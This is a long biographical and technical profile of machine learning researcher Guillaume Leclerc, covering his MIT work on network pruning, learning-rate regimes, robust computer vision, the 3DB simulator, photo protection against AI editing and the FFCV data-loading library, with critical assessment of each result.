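# Guillaume Leclerc: machine learning research at MIT and work at OpenAI

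## Education, collaborators and career

Guillaume Leclerc is a machine learning researcher who earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under Aleksander Madry, with a thesis dated May 2024. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, lists Leclerc as a contributor to its o1 language model. Leclerc is best known as a co-author of four projects from Madry's group: 3DB, a simulator for finding where vision systems fail; FFCV, a software library that speeds up training; and datamodels and TRAK, two methods for tracing a model's output back to the examples it learned from. Nearly all of this work is joint, much of it with the same few people.

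Most of the experiments involve image classifiers, which are programs that take in a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as "teapot" or "tennis ball". In these experiments, the classifier is usually a neural network, made of layers of simple units called neurons. Its behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm runs a set of labelled pictures, the training set, through the network, measures how wrong the answers are with a number called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Researchers keep other pictures back as a test set because they want the network to be accurate on images that weren't used in training.

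ImageNet, the standard collection for this kind of work, has 1.3 million labelled training images in 1,000 classes. *FFCV* (Leclerc, Ilyas and colleagues, 2023) uses it for most of its case studies. CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes, and training on it takes little enough compute to repeat many times.

### From evolutionary computation to databases

The earliest paper under Leclerc's name is *The Seamless Peer And Cloud Evolution Framework* (2016), which Leclerc, Auerbach and colleagues wrote at the Laboratory of Intelligent Systems at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. It concerns evolutionary algorithms, which look for a good design by generating many candidates, scoring each one and breeding the next generation from the best. Scoring is slow when the candidates are simulated robots, and the paper cites an earlier robotics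 experiment that took more than 100 years of processor time.

Their system let anyone start such an experiment from a web page. The visitor's browser held the population of candidates and sent each one to a central server. The server passed it for scoring to the connected machine with the lightest load, either another visitor's browser or a rented cloud server, and sent the score back. They tried the system on RoboGen, an open-source platform for evolving robots' bodies and brains together. They acknowledged that a user who connected many machines got no priority over one who connected none, and that for candidates that are quick to score, the network delay would cancel out the gain.

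This is probably the same Leclerc. The computer science author database csauthors lists the 2016 paper with the MIT papers and the thesis in its entry *Guillaume Leclerc*, but such databases sometimes merge people who share a name. An interest in making heavy computation more efficient also fits the later work, though this is suggestive at best. The paper mentions no degree, and Leclerc's education before MIT remains unconfirmed.

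Leclerc's record at MIT begins in June 2018, at the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Leclerc was first author of *Smallify* (2018), with Manasi Vartak, Raul Castro Fernandez, Tim Kraska and Samuel Madden. *Smallify* addressed the practical problem that engineers usually fix a network's size before training it, and a network that is too large runs slowly. Many existing methods trained the large network first and then removed individual connections. This leaves zeros scattered through the tables of weights, which graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic, handle badly.

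*Smallify* shrinks the network during training. It starts with one that is deliberately too big and multiplies the output of each neuron *i* by an adjustable switch, βᵢ. Training then minimises

total loss = prediction loss + λ · (|β₁| + |β₂| + …) + λ₂ · (size of the weights)

The middle term penalizes every switch that is not zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which controls how small the network ends up. The last term stops training from lowering the penalty by making all the switches tiny and the weights correspondingly large, which would leave the network's behavior unchanged. In practice, the switch of a useless neuron rarely lands on zero. It stays close to zero and keeps changing sign, so the software tracks how much the sign varies. Once that variation passes a set threshold, the software deletes the whole neuron while training continues, which leaves no gaps in the remaining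 tables of weights.

On CIFAR-10, the best network found this way reached 92.07% accuracy, the same as the best conventionally trained one, at less than half the size. Accepting one percentage point less accuracy allowed a network about 35 times smaller, and the smaller networks ran up to six times faster. The conventional networks had fifteen layer sizes to choose, too many to search, so Leclerc and colleagues scaled them all together using a common rule of thumb. A better hand-made design might have narrowed the gap.

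Leclerc also co-wrote *SageDB* with Kraska and Madden, a paper at the 2019 Conference on Innovative Data Systems Research, a database meeting. Its ten authors, who included Alizadeh, came from MIT, Google and Brown University. Database systems are normally general-purpose, so the same software can serve a bank and a weather service. The abstract envisions a system that specialises itself by learning models of the data, users' queries and the hardware, and using them to work out how best to store and fetch data. Leclerc is listed seventh, but the names after Kraska are in alphabetical order, so his position does not indicate what he contributed.

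### Two regimes of training

Leclerc's first paper with Madry, *The Two Regimes of Deep Network Training* (February 2020), studied the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. Practitioners commonly start with a high rate and lower it in stages, largely by intuition. The paper distinguished two extremes. In the "large-step" regime, the rate is as high as it can go without training breaking down. In the "small-step" regime, it is the highest rate at which the loss still falls steadily. With small steps, the loss dropped smoothly and ended lower, but the resulting networks did worse on test images. With large steps, the loss fluctuated and stayed higher, but this phase contributed most to accuracy on new images.

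Leclerc and Madry found that small-step and large-step training differed most clearly in the effect of momentum, a common technique that adds part of the previous steps to the current one. Momentum sped up small-step training considerably. It had no discernible benefit in large-step training, because a suitable change in the learning rate produced nearly the same loss curve without it. They suggest informally that large steps throw the weights from one valley of the loss into another, so the accumulated direction keeps pointing toward a low point that the weights can no longer reach.

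If the phases are that different, it makes sense to tune them separately. They tried a schedule with only two stages, the first without momentum and the second with more than usual. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it matched or beat a popular three-stage schedule for at least one switching point. That is a fairly weak test, because the best switching point is visible only after trying several, and on ImageNet the compute needed for training limited them to a few hand-picked ones. They also could not find a sharp boundary between the regimes, since learning rates in the middle gave a mixture of both behaviours.

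### Madry's group and the main papers

An MIT CSAIL profile page last updated in February 2022 lists Leclerc as a graduate student in "Reliable and Robust Machine Learning", a project led by Madry. The group says it aims to gain a "principled understanding" of current machine learning tools and to make them robust and reliable. For example, a robust vision system keeps giving the right answer when the picture changes in ways that should not matter.

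ML Anthology's *Leclerc, Guillaume*, an entry in an index of machine learning publications, lists eight papers from 2022 and 2023, with Madry on all eight and Andrew Ilyas on seven. Ilyas, Sung Min Park and Logan Engstrom, all at MIT, shared first authorship of *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022), which introduced simple functions that predict a model's output from the list of its training examples. Park was also first author of *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), which presented a method for studying the same kind of question with much less computation. Engstrom shared first authorship of FFCV with Leclerc and Ilyas, and MIT CSAIL's page *Logan Engstrom* still listed Engstrom as a graduate student in Madry's project in December 2025.

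Hadi Salman, who co-wrote five of the eight papers, worked at Microsoft Research before taking a doctorate under Madry. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) notes that Leclerc and Salman did part of the work while at Microsoft Research, and four of their co-authors list Microsoft as their affiliation. The note gives no dates or job titles, so it could refer to an internship or something longer.

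One of the eight papers also involves neuroscience. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compares artificial networks with neurons in the primate visual system. The remaining three concern protecting photographs against malicious AI editing, attacks that plant altered examples in training data, and extra training for CLIP, a model that links images with text.

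The table lists the main papers. Those from 2018 onwards either carry Leclerc's MIT address or have Madry as a co-author, which helps exclude papers by others with the same name. If a preprint came out before the conference version, the table gives the conference year.

| Year | Paper | Venue | Leclerc's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *The Seamless Peer And Cloud Evolution Framework* | GECCO | First of four |
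| 2018 | *Smallify* | Preprint | First of five |
| 2019 | *SageDB* | CIDR | Seventh of ten |
| 2020 | *The Two Regimes of Deep Network Training* | Preprint | First of two |
| 2022 | *3DB* | NeurIPS | First of twelve, equal contribution with Salman and Ilyas |
| 2022 | *Datamodels* | ICML | Fourth of five |
| 2022 | *Adversarially trained neural representations* | ICML | Third of seven |
| 2023 | *FFCV* | CVPR | First of six, equal contribution with Ilyas and Engstrom |
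| 2023 | *TRAK* | ICML | Fourth of five |
| 2023 | *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* | ICML | Second of seven |
| 2023 | *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* | ICML | Third of five |
| 2023 | *Extra Training Provides a Strong Baseline for CLIP* | NeurIPS workshop | Fourth of five |

In machine learning papers, the first author has usually done the most work and the last is usually the supervisor, while the positions between are hard to interpret. By that convention, Leclerc helped to lead 3DB and FFCV and contributed to Datamodels and TRAK, which others led.

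### The thesis and OpenAI

Leclerc earned a doctorate from MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, with Madry as advisor. The library record lists the thesis, *Robust Computer Vision beyond Lₚ Adversaries* (Leclerc, 2024), with a date of May 2024 and a submission date of 10 July 2024. The thesis covers Leclerc's work on robustness, including 3DB, and its abstract doesn't mention FFCV or the tracing of training data.

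OpenAI credits Leclerc on its contributions page for o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. He is listed alphabetically with more than ninety others in the "Contributors" tier of "Reasoning Research". Salman is one tier up, under "Core Contributors", as are Shibani Santurkar, a co-author of 3DB, and Dimitris Tsipras, who is on none of the papers in the table. Madry is listed under "Supporting Leadership" and also under "Safety Leadership", in a separate section on technical safety that does not include Leclerc.

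Several people from the MIT papers worked on the same model, but the page gives neither Leclerc's task nor a starting date, so it doesn't show whether the job began before or after the thesis was finished. The entry in *Guillaume Leclerc* also lists the 2024 *OpenAI o1 System Card*, the company's report on the model's safety testing, among Leclerc's publications, but this does not establish that Leclerc did any of the testing. The papers and the MIT and OpenAI pages mention no later role, and no talk, interview or signed statement by Leclerc on AI safety or policy, though any of these may exist.

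## Robust computer vision, the subject of the doctoral thesis

Any measure of robustness depends on which changes to a picture it covers. Most research, including influential early work by Madry, has considered any small change to the pixels. In the thesis, Leclerc argues that this leaves out much of what goes wrong in practice, such as unusual lighting, a partly hidden object or an unexpected background, and presents tools for testing such changes.

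### Small changes to pixels

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A perturbation, δ, is a list of the same length that holds the amount to add to each number. Its Lp norm measures its size:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

An Lp-bounded perturbation is one whose Lp norm is at most a fixed limit ε. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed lists of numbers. As p grows, the largest single change counts for more, and the L∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any one number.

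Suppose an attacker changes one pixel from (100, 150, 200) to (103, 146, 200) and nothing else in the image. The changes are 3, −4 and 0, so the L2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the L∞ norm is 4. Researchers usually divide pixel values by 255 first, which makes the L∞ norm 4/255. That is also a common limit in ImageNet experiments, and it allows an attacker to change every color value in the image by up to four levels. An L2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes across the whole image. On the rescaled values, turning one black pixel white gives an L2 norm of √3, or about 1.73. A change with an L2 norm of 1, spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each color value by less than one level out of 255.

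Random changes this small rarely matter, but an attacker can choose them to do the most damage. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem of training against such an attacker as

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. The inner part finds the perturbation that raises the current network's loss the most. The outer part adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation. To approximate the inner part, the training software moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cuts any change that exceeds the limit back to the limit, and repeats. It then trains the network on the altered image with the correct label.

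If the loss were small for every allowed perturbation, no attack within the limit could succeed. But nobody can check every perturbation, and the search might miss the worst one. Madry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found very similar final losses. This suggests, but does not prove, that other attacks of the same general type would not do much better. The team's best CIFAR-10 network still classified only 46% of attacked images correctly.

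Networks have improved since, but attackers can still cause many extra errors, even on the measure that adversarial training is meant to improve. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four strong adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. The best one correctly classified 79.7% of ordinary images and 62.3% of images altered by a standard set of attacks with an L∞ limit of 4/255.

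### Do robust models behave more like people?

In the thesis, Leclerc observes that adversarially trained models behave more like human vision than other models do, and that they are about as robust as people when judged by Lp perturbations alone. Yet people still do much better at practical visual tasks. Leclerc concludes that Lp robustness is useful but incomplete, and that closing the gap may require more sophisticated perturbations.

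There is good evidence that the features that influence a robust network also influence people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs and showed each one for a fifth of a second to people, who then chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. The alterations had an L2 limit of 30, a size at which random noise does not affect people's answers. Perturbations computed from an ordinary network also had very little effect. When the team computed them from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original picture. The team could also steer people towards a category chosen in advance. People picked that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

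Brain measurements support the same conclusion. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that adversarially trained networks predicted the recorded responses of neurons in macaque monkeys' V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, better than ordinary networks did. In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026), software that matched human brain scans to the pictures people had been looking at worked better when it used adversarially trained versions of CLIP.

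The resemblance has limits. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one chose "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time, but each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people only about half the time.

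The four classifiers were bound to average 50%, however closely they matched human vision, because the two behind each picture always disagreed and every human answer had to match exactly one of them. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures. They matched people's answers 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between one person and another. Adversarial training seems to bring models closer to human vision but still leave a sizeable gap.

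### Comparing networks with a monkey's brain

The claim that robust models are on a par with humans is more surprising. The closest measurement among Leclerc's papers is by Guo and colleagues, who used electrodes to record from one monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway for recognising objects. They analysed 21 recording sites, each of which picked up signals from several neurons.

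For each site, the team looked for the largest change in firing that a perturbation within a given L2 limit could cause. They divided this change by the site's normal variation across unaltered images so they could compare the site with a unit in an artificial network. A computer can work out damaging perturbations from a network's weights, but nobody has the equivalent for a brain, so Guo and colleagues built a stand-in by fitting an adversarially trained image classifier to predict firing at the 21 sites.

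On each of six days, they computed the perturbations that changed the stand-in's predictions most. They showed the monkey the original and altered images for a tenth of a second each, recorded the responses, and used them to improve the stand-in for the next day. With perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 1, the measured effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last.

An ordinary network was about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons to perturbations of the same size, but two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The gap between these two networks and the neurons could be larger than measured, because the team attacked the networks directly but used an imperfect stand-in for the neurons, which can only underestimate how much they can be disturbed. On average, a perturbation of 4.0 was enough to make a neural site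 respond as strongly to a picture from a category it normally responded to weakly as to one from its preferred category.

These results show that individual sites in one monkey's IT cortex are at least as easy to disturb as units in a robust network. The experiment did not test what the monkey recognised, so it doesn't show that the monkey would mistake one object for another. The only human data came from a separate test, in which 50 people judged whether two images were identical. With perturbations of size 1, they were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. So changes that people could not see were large enough to alter the responses of a monkey's neurons. Guo and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Primate object recognition may be less robust than people assume, or the brain may correct the errors of single neurons by combining signals from many neurons or at a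 later stage.

Later work makes it less likely that this monkey was unusual. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues used a similar method on three rhesus macaques in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025). They raised the activity of chosen IT sites with nearly invisible changes to photographs, sometimes beyond the range that natural images produced, while nearby sites changed much less. This supports the finding that IT neurons are sensitive, but not the ranking, because the study did not compare the neurons' robustness with that of networks.

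For humans, the 2023 experiment with nine categories is better evidence, and its result is slightly different. Gaziv and colleagues found that people typically needed about twice as strong a perturbation as a robust network to be misled equally often. People were therefore more robust than the network, though the gap is small considering how fragile ordinary networks are. The perturbations were also much larger than those in the monkey experiment. Guo and colleagues point out that with an L2 limit above 20, it is easy to change people's answers by pasting in another object, in which case the viewer is arguably not making a mistake. The perturbations Gaziv and colleagues used were subtler than that, since simply blending in pictures from the target category did not work, but it is debatable whether the altered pictures still showed only the original animal.

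Leclerc's comparison with humans therefore goes further than the monkey recordings can support. "Roughly comparable" would fit the wider evidence better.

### What Lp limits leave out

The thesis's argument depends on robust models and people being about equally robust by the Lp measure. If people are in fact twice as robust, better Lp robustness might explain some of their advantage on practical tasks.

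An Lp limit small enough to keep a picture looking the same excludes many changes that leave its contents easy to recognise. Brightening a photograph by 20 levels out of 255 gives an L∞ norm five times the usual limit, and turning a mug around or moving it to another table changes many pixels by far more. A model could therefore be perfectly robust within the limit and still fail on these changes. Madry and colleagues had already acknowledged part of this problem in early work, where they called broader notions of similarity between images an important direction for future research.

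Other researchers have reached the same view without comparing models to brains. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) note that most defences are tested against the same kind of attack used in training, although developers are unlikely to know in advance everything a deployed system will meet. They created ImageNet-UA, a set of tests that measures robustness to attacks the developer did not anticipate. Leclerc's approach was to change the scene before the image is made.

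### 3DB, a simulator for finding failures

3DB is free software for testing vision models on computer-generated scenes. The user provides digital 3D objects, such as a mug or a hammer, and surroundings to put them in, then chooses what may vary. Leclerc and colleagues call these settings controls. They include the object's pose and surface texture, the background, the lighting and the camera's zoom. A search policy selects which combinations to try, either by working through a grid of values or by sampling at random. The renderer, a 3D graphics program called Blender by default, turns each combination into a realistic image. The software then runs the image through the vision model and records whether the model's answer was right.

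3DB can combine controls, so it can find failures that depend on more than one of them. For example, the classifier in the paper was usually very accurate on an orange at double zoom, but failed at that zoom against one well-lit mountain background. Testing zoom and background separately would have missed this. Users can also write their own controls and replace any part of the system, including the renderer.

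All the case studies used ResNet-18, a fairly small network that correctly classified 69.8% of ImageNet's validation images. In one, Leclerc and colleagues wrapped objects such as a teapot and a banana in seven animal skins, including zebra and crocodile. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had earlier found that networks of this kind tend to rely on texture, while people rely on shape, but they had used artificial-looking composite pictures. Among images that the network had classified correctly with the original texture, changing the texture cut accuracy by 90–95%. The new labels usually fitted the animal skin better than the object's shape. The longer version of Leclerc and colleagues' paper notes an exception, a retextured pitcher that the network most often labelled "vase", perhaps because the vases in its training images had such varied surfaces that it had to rely on shape.

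In the other case study, the classifier did worse on a coffee mug whenever the inside was visible. Mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so Leclerc and colleagues suspected that the classifier was partly recognising the drink. They wrote a control that filled the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and rendered the mug from angles that showed the contents. The classifier gave the same answer for every liquid from only 20.7% of those viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. Adding water shifted its answers towards "bucket", and adding milk towards "cup" or "pill bottle". One author got from the initial suspicion to this result in less than a day.

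One reason for caution is that the classifier rarely recognised this mug. Even in an easy pose on a plain white background, it was right only 13.4% of the time, compared with 42% for ImageNet photographs of mugs. Its answers may therefore have been less stable than for an object it recognised well.

A simulator is useful only if the failures it finds also happen with real objects. To check this, Leclerc and colleagues built a digital copy of a real room and gathered eight objects that matched their 3D models. For each object, they picked five simulated scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They then recreated and photographed these scenes in the room, using a phone app to line everything up. The simulated results correctly predicted whether the classifier would be right on the photograph 85% of the time.

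This is a good result, since half the scenes were failures by design and a simulator with no predictive value would have scored about 50%. But the test was small, with one classifier in one room, and sampling error alone could shift the figure by about eight percentage points either way. Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill, probably because their surfaces are harder to simulate.

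The case studies also provide only limited evidence about the thesis's argument. They tested an ordinary classifier, not an adversarially trained one, and did not test people on the same rendered images. They show that realistic changes to a scene can cause serious errors, which is reason enough to test for them, but they do not show how much of the problem remains after adversarial training.

### Scanning objects cheaply

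In principle, researchers could use 3DB's images to train models as well as test them. They would need a large supply of realistic 3D objects, and Leclerc identifies the lack of open collections as the main obstacle. Artists can make the objects by hand, but this is slow. The usual alternative is photogrammetry, which reconstructs an object's shape from many photographs. Leclerc and colleagues explain that photogrammetry cannot capture how metallic or reflective a surface is, and tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour. They had to adjust their scanned objects by hand.

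The thesis proposes an inexpensive scanning process that captures an object's shape and material at the same time. The renderer needs the material to compute how the object would look under different light. If the scan records a lamp's highlight as part of a kettle's surface color, the highlight will stay in place when the user moves the lamp.

Leclerc hopes to combine large collections of such objects with differentiable renderers, which can calculate how a slight change to the scene affects the image. Researchers could then use the same worst-case formula, with δ standing for a change in pose or lighting instead of pixel values. The published version of 3DB does not do this. Its default renderer cannot calculate these effects, and Leclerc and colleagues used it mainly to measure average performance across many scenes, not to find the worst one. The thesis presents the training method as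 a promising possibility, and whether it would narrow the gap with human vision is an open question.

### Protecting photographs from AI editing

Adversarial perturbations can also make personal photographs harder to manipulate, as Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) showed in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*. Leclerc was one of the paper's equal first authors. The editing model, Stable Diffusion, converts a photograph into a compact numerical code and generates the edited picture from it. The simpler of their two methods adds a perturbation, with an L∞ limit of 16/255, that makes the code resemble that of a plain grey image. The stronger one targets the whole editing process, so that the model also largely ignores the user's written instructions. Across 60 edits, they measured how similar the results were to edits of the unprotected photographs, on a scale where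 1 means identical. Random noise of the same strength scored 0.75, the simpler method 0.58 and the stronger one 0.50. The protection may not last, since someone could crop or filter the photograph, or wait for a newer model. Salman and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They reply that researchers already know ways to make perturbations survive such alterations, and that AI developers could train future models to respond to today's perturbations, in effect planting a backdoor for a good purpose. Such training would require developers to cooperate, voluntarily or under legal pressure, and photographs would remain unprotected against models whose developers refused.

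Later research suggests that the objection was serious. *BlurGuard* (2025) demonstrates weaknesses in existing protections and proposes a more robust one, but notes that no perturbation helps once an unprotected copy is public. *MIRAGE* (2026) addresses a different problem. Earlier methods usually require access to the editing model's weights, which companies keep private. Its perturbations instead cause the safety filters of commercial editors to misclassify a harmless photograph as forbidden, so the service refuses to edit it. This worked more than 88% of the time on several commercial systems, though a company could presumably undo it by making its filter more robust.

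## FFCV, a library for faster model training

Research on vision models involves training many networks, often the same one repeatedly with small changes. FFCV, short for Fast Forward Computer Vision, is a free library that speeds up this training by supplying data faster. It leaves the training algorithm unchanged.

### Finding the slowest stage

A training image passes through three stages. The computer first reads it from disk or memory. The main processor (CPU) then decompresses it, cuts out and resizes a random part, sometimes flips it left to right, and rescales the pixel values. Finally, the GPU uses it to update the network's weights. All three stages run at once on different images, so the slowest one limits the overall speed. The usual measure of speed is throughput, the number of images a stage handles per second.

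Leclerc and colleagues timed these stages on ImageNet, using the standard example code for PyTorch, a popular machine learning framework. They rented an Amazon machine with eight A100 GPUs and enough memory to hold all 1.3 million training images. To time the GPUs alone, they reused the same data repeatedly so that the machine had nothing to load.

| Work done | Time for one pass through ImageNet | Images per second |
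|---|---|---|
| Reading only | About 75 seconds | About 17,000 |
| Reading and processing | About 1,200 seconds | About 1,100 |
| Computing on the GPUs only | About 40 seconds | About 32,000 |

The last row is an estimate based on their finding that training could run about 30 times faster if loading took no time. When they ran all three stages together, a pass still took about 1,200 seconds, so the GPUs were idle roughly 97% of the time.

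A faster loader has to improve both reading and processing. Even if processing took no time, each pass would still need 75 seconds for reading. Training would then be 16 times faster instead of 30, and the GPUs would still spend almost half their time waiting. Reading would also be much slower on a machine that could not hold the images in memory.

### How the library works

Image collections usually store each picture as a separate file, in a folder named after its label. This makes them easy to browse, but the computer has to fetch over a million small files in random order. FFCV first copies the whole collection into one file, with the extension .beton, which has four parts:

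- The header records general facts, such as the number of examples and the kinds of data in each.
- The data table holds a short entry for each example, including details such as the image's resolution and a pointer to where the image is stored.
- The heap storage holds the images themselves, in blocks called pages, which are 8 megabytes each by default.
- The allocation table keeps track of which regions of the heap storage are in use.

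Pages waste a little space, but they let the software read data in large chunks. The data table lets it go straight to any example, which helps when training on a chosen subset. Users can also decide how much to compress the images. JPEG files take up far less room than raw pixels, but the CPU must decompress them on every pass. FFCV can store some images as JPEGs and others as raw pixels, which lets users balance storage against processing.

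The best way to read the file depends on how much memory the machine has. If the dataset fits in memory, FFCV relies on the operating system to keep a copy of recently read data there. After the first pass, every read comes from that copy, which several training runs on the same machine can share.

If the dataset does not fit in memory, the operating system has to predict which data to keep, and its predictions are poor when a program reads images in random order. FFCV sets the order at the start of each pass, so it can load pages before they are needed. Leclerc and colleagues call this "process caching".

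For very slow storage, such as a network drive, FFCV also offers quasi-random sampling. Training uses images in small groups called batches. FFCV shuffles the pages, keeps one page in memory for each image in a batch, and draws each batch only from those pages. With batches of 256 images and the default page size, this takes about 2 gigabytes of memory. The order is less random than a full shuffle because images on the same page tend to come up around the same time. *The Bottleneck Doctor*, FFCV's guide to choosing among these options, warns that quasi-random sampling does not yet work for training distributed across several GPUs.

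FFCV speeds up processing by translating the user's processing steps into machine code. Researchers usually write these steps in Python, which is easy to change but slow to run. FFCV checks which steps a tool called Numba can translate, joins each group of neighbouring ones into a single function, and compiles these functions when training starts. Steps that Numba cannot handle still run as ordinary Python. If only the third of five steps is one of these, FFCV compiles the first two together and the last two together.

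Repeatedly requesting and releasing memory also takes time, so each step in FFCV declares in advance how much it needs, and the library reserves all of it once at the start of a pass. The reserved memory works as a ring of slots. The CPU fills one slot while the GPU uses a full one, and each waits if it catches up with the other.

Compiling the code also lets FFCV use threads, or lines of work within a program, that share memory. Standard Python has a global interpreter lock, which lets only one thread run Python code at a time. Most loaders get around the lock by starting several programs, called processes, but these have their own memory and must pass finished images back to the main program. Compiled code does not need the lock, so several threads can work on the same batch and write each image directly into place. Adding more threads barely increases memory use, and FFCV can copy data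 to the GPU while training continues.

### What the case studies found

In the best-known result, Leclerc and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet to 75% accuracy in about 20 minutes, using the same type of machine as before. They stored half the images as JPEGs and half as raw pixels, which took up 339 gigabytes and still fitted in memory. The project's main page, FFCV's *Fast Forward Computer Vision*, lists a run of 16 passes through the data that took 14.9 minutes and reached 73.8% accuracy, and one of 24 passes that took 21.7 minutes and reached 75.6%.

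In the second study, they trained eight copies of the smaller ResNet-18 at once, each with one GPU and an eighth of the CPU capacity. This is useful for comparing settings or measuring how much results vary between runs, and Madry's group needed large numbers of trained models for its work on datamodels. All eight runs could share one copy of the data in memory, and running them together slowed none of them down. The conference version of the paper gives the rate as 14 models per minute, but this is almost certainly a slip for 14 per hour. The shortest ResNet-18 run on the project page takes 35 minutes on one GPU, so eight GPUs would finish just under 14 models in an hour.

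The third study covered machines with too little memory to hold the dataset. Leclerc and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images stored on a network drive, changing two lines of code to turn on process caching and quasi-random sampling. Training was again faster than with PyTorch's standard loader.

The last study was on sparse regression, which looks for a simple formula that predicts an outcome from only a few of the available measurements. The test problem had 100,000 examples with 50,000 measurements each. Replacing only the loader in an existing program made it 1.6 times faster. This gain is much smaller than the ImageNet timings might suggest, but it shows that the approach also works outside computer vision.

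### How much of the gain comes from loading?

The 20-minute result comes from combining a faster loader with several known ways to train faster or more accurately. One is progressive resizing, which starts with images 160 pixels wide and moves to 192 pixels three-quarters of the way through. An image 160 pixels wide has about half as many pixels as the usual 224-pixel one, so the GPU has much less to compute. Another is test-time augmentation, which has the trained network classify altered copies of each test image and combines the answers. The learning rate also falls in a straight line instead of dropping in stages.

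The standard PyTorch example makes 90 passes through ImageNet. At 1,200 seconds each, these would take roughly 30 hours, about 83 times as long as FFCV's 24-pass run. Making fewer passes accounts for a factor of almost four, which is unrelated to data loading. The remaining factor of about 22 comes from faster passes, which took about 54 seconds each.

Most of that second factor must be due to loading, since smaller images save little time when the GPUs are already waiting for data. But the loader and the training techniques also depend on each other. FFCV's run averaged about 24,000 images per second, more than PyTorch's loader could read in the earlier test, so training with that loader would have lost much of the benefit of progressive resizing.

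The factor of 22 also depends on a slow baseline, a PyTorch example that Leclerc and colleagues themselves call naive and unoptimised. Figures from MosaicML, a company that develops training software, suggest that a carefully tuned setup can run much faster without FFCV. Leavitt's *Mosaic ResNet Deep Dive* reports 9,225 images per second on the same type of Amazon machine for a recipe that did not use FFCV and altered its images more heavily. That is more than eight times the throughput of the PyTorch example.

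When MosaicML added FFCV to Composer, its training library, the improvement was smaller still. According to the release notes, reproduced by Safety CLI, FFCV made training a ResNet-56 16% faster, on top of Composer's existing improvements. The gain from FFCV can be anywhere from modest to very large, depending on how much the old data loader limited the GPUs.

Leavitt also shows how much the other techniques matter. FFCV's longest ResNet-50 run reached 78.4% accuracy in 77.2 minutes. One of MosaicML's recipes reached 79.4% in 60.4 minutes with the same loader and type of machine, so the difference came from the training methods. Leavitt objects to test-time augmentation in such comparisons because it raises accuracy without adding to the measured training time, and he removed it when rerunning FFCV's recipe. The objection is fair, but it concerns the 20-minute record rather than the speed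 of the loader.

### Comparisons with other fast loaders

In the preprint, Leclerc and colleagues compare FFCV's loading speed only with that of PyTorch's standard loader. They explain that they left out specialised tools such as DALI, NVIDIA's data loading library, because these tend to be less versatile and much harder to use, and because they wanted to show what a simple replacement could achieve. This comparison makes sense for a researcher who would otherwise keep the standard loader, but it does not help someone choosing between FFCV and DALI.

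The conference version does include DALI, and Leclerc and colleagues found FFCV faster in all three ImageNet studies, though its lead was smaller than over PyTorch. However, they ran DALI without dedicated JPEG-decoding hardware because not all GPUs have it. In the test with eight models, FFCV also read raw pixels, so it had no JPEGs to decode. Skipping that step is a legitimate advantage of FFCV's design for anyone with enough storage, but the comparison does not show which library would be faster if DALI used the decoding hardware.

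The two versions also describe the ResNet-50 result differently. The conference paper calls FFCV's balance of speed and accuracy "state-of-the-art" and claims that it matches the best competing systems in half the time. The preprint uses the safer word "competitive" and notes that the MosaicML figures used for comparison date from February 2022, before MosaicML adopted FFCV.

*An Overview of the Data-Loader Landscape* (Ofeidis, Kiedanski and Tassiulas, 2022) independently compared seven loaders, not including DALI, on a workstation with two GPUs. FFCV seemed to be the fastest, and did especially well with both GPUs. Adding the second GPU more than doubled its speed, which should be impossible. The researchers attributed this to too few repeated runs, and most of their timings covered only about ten batches. They also found that FFCV could not read data from Amazon's online storage or alter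 labels during loading, and concluded that small and medium-sized projects would gain too little to justify switching. They thanked Activeloop, which makes a competing loader, for support and computing resources.

*Scalable and Performant Data Loading* (Hira, Puhrsch and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, argues that converting every dataset to FFCV's .beton format adds a step to maintain and may mean storing the data twice. It also says that FFCV has no built-in way to combine several datasets, which developers often need.

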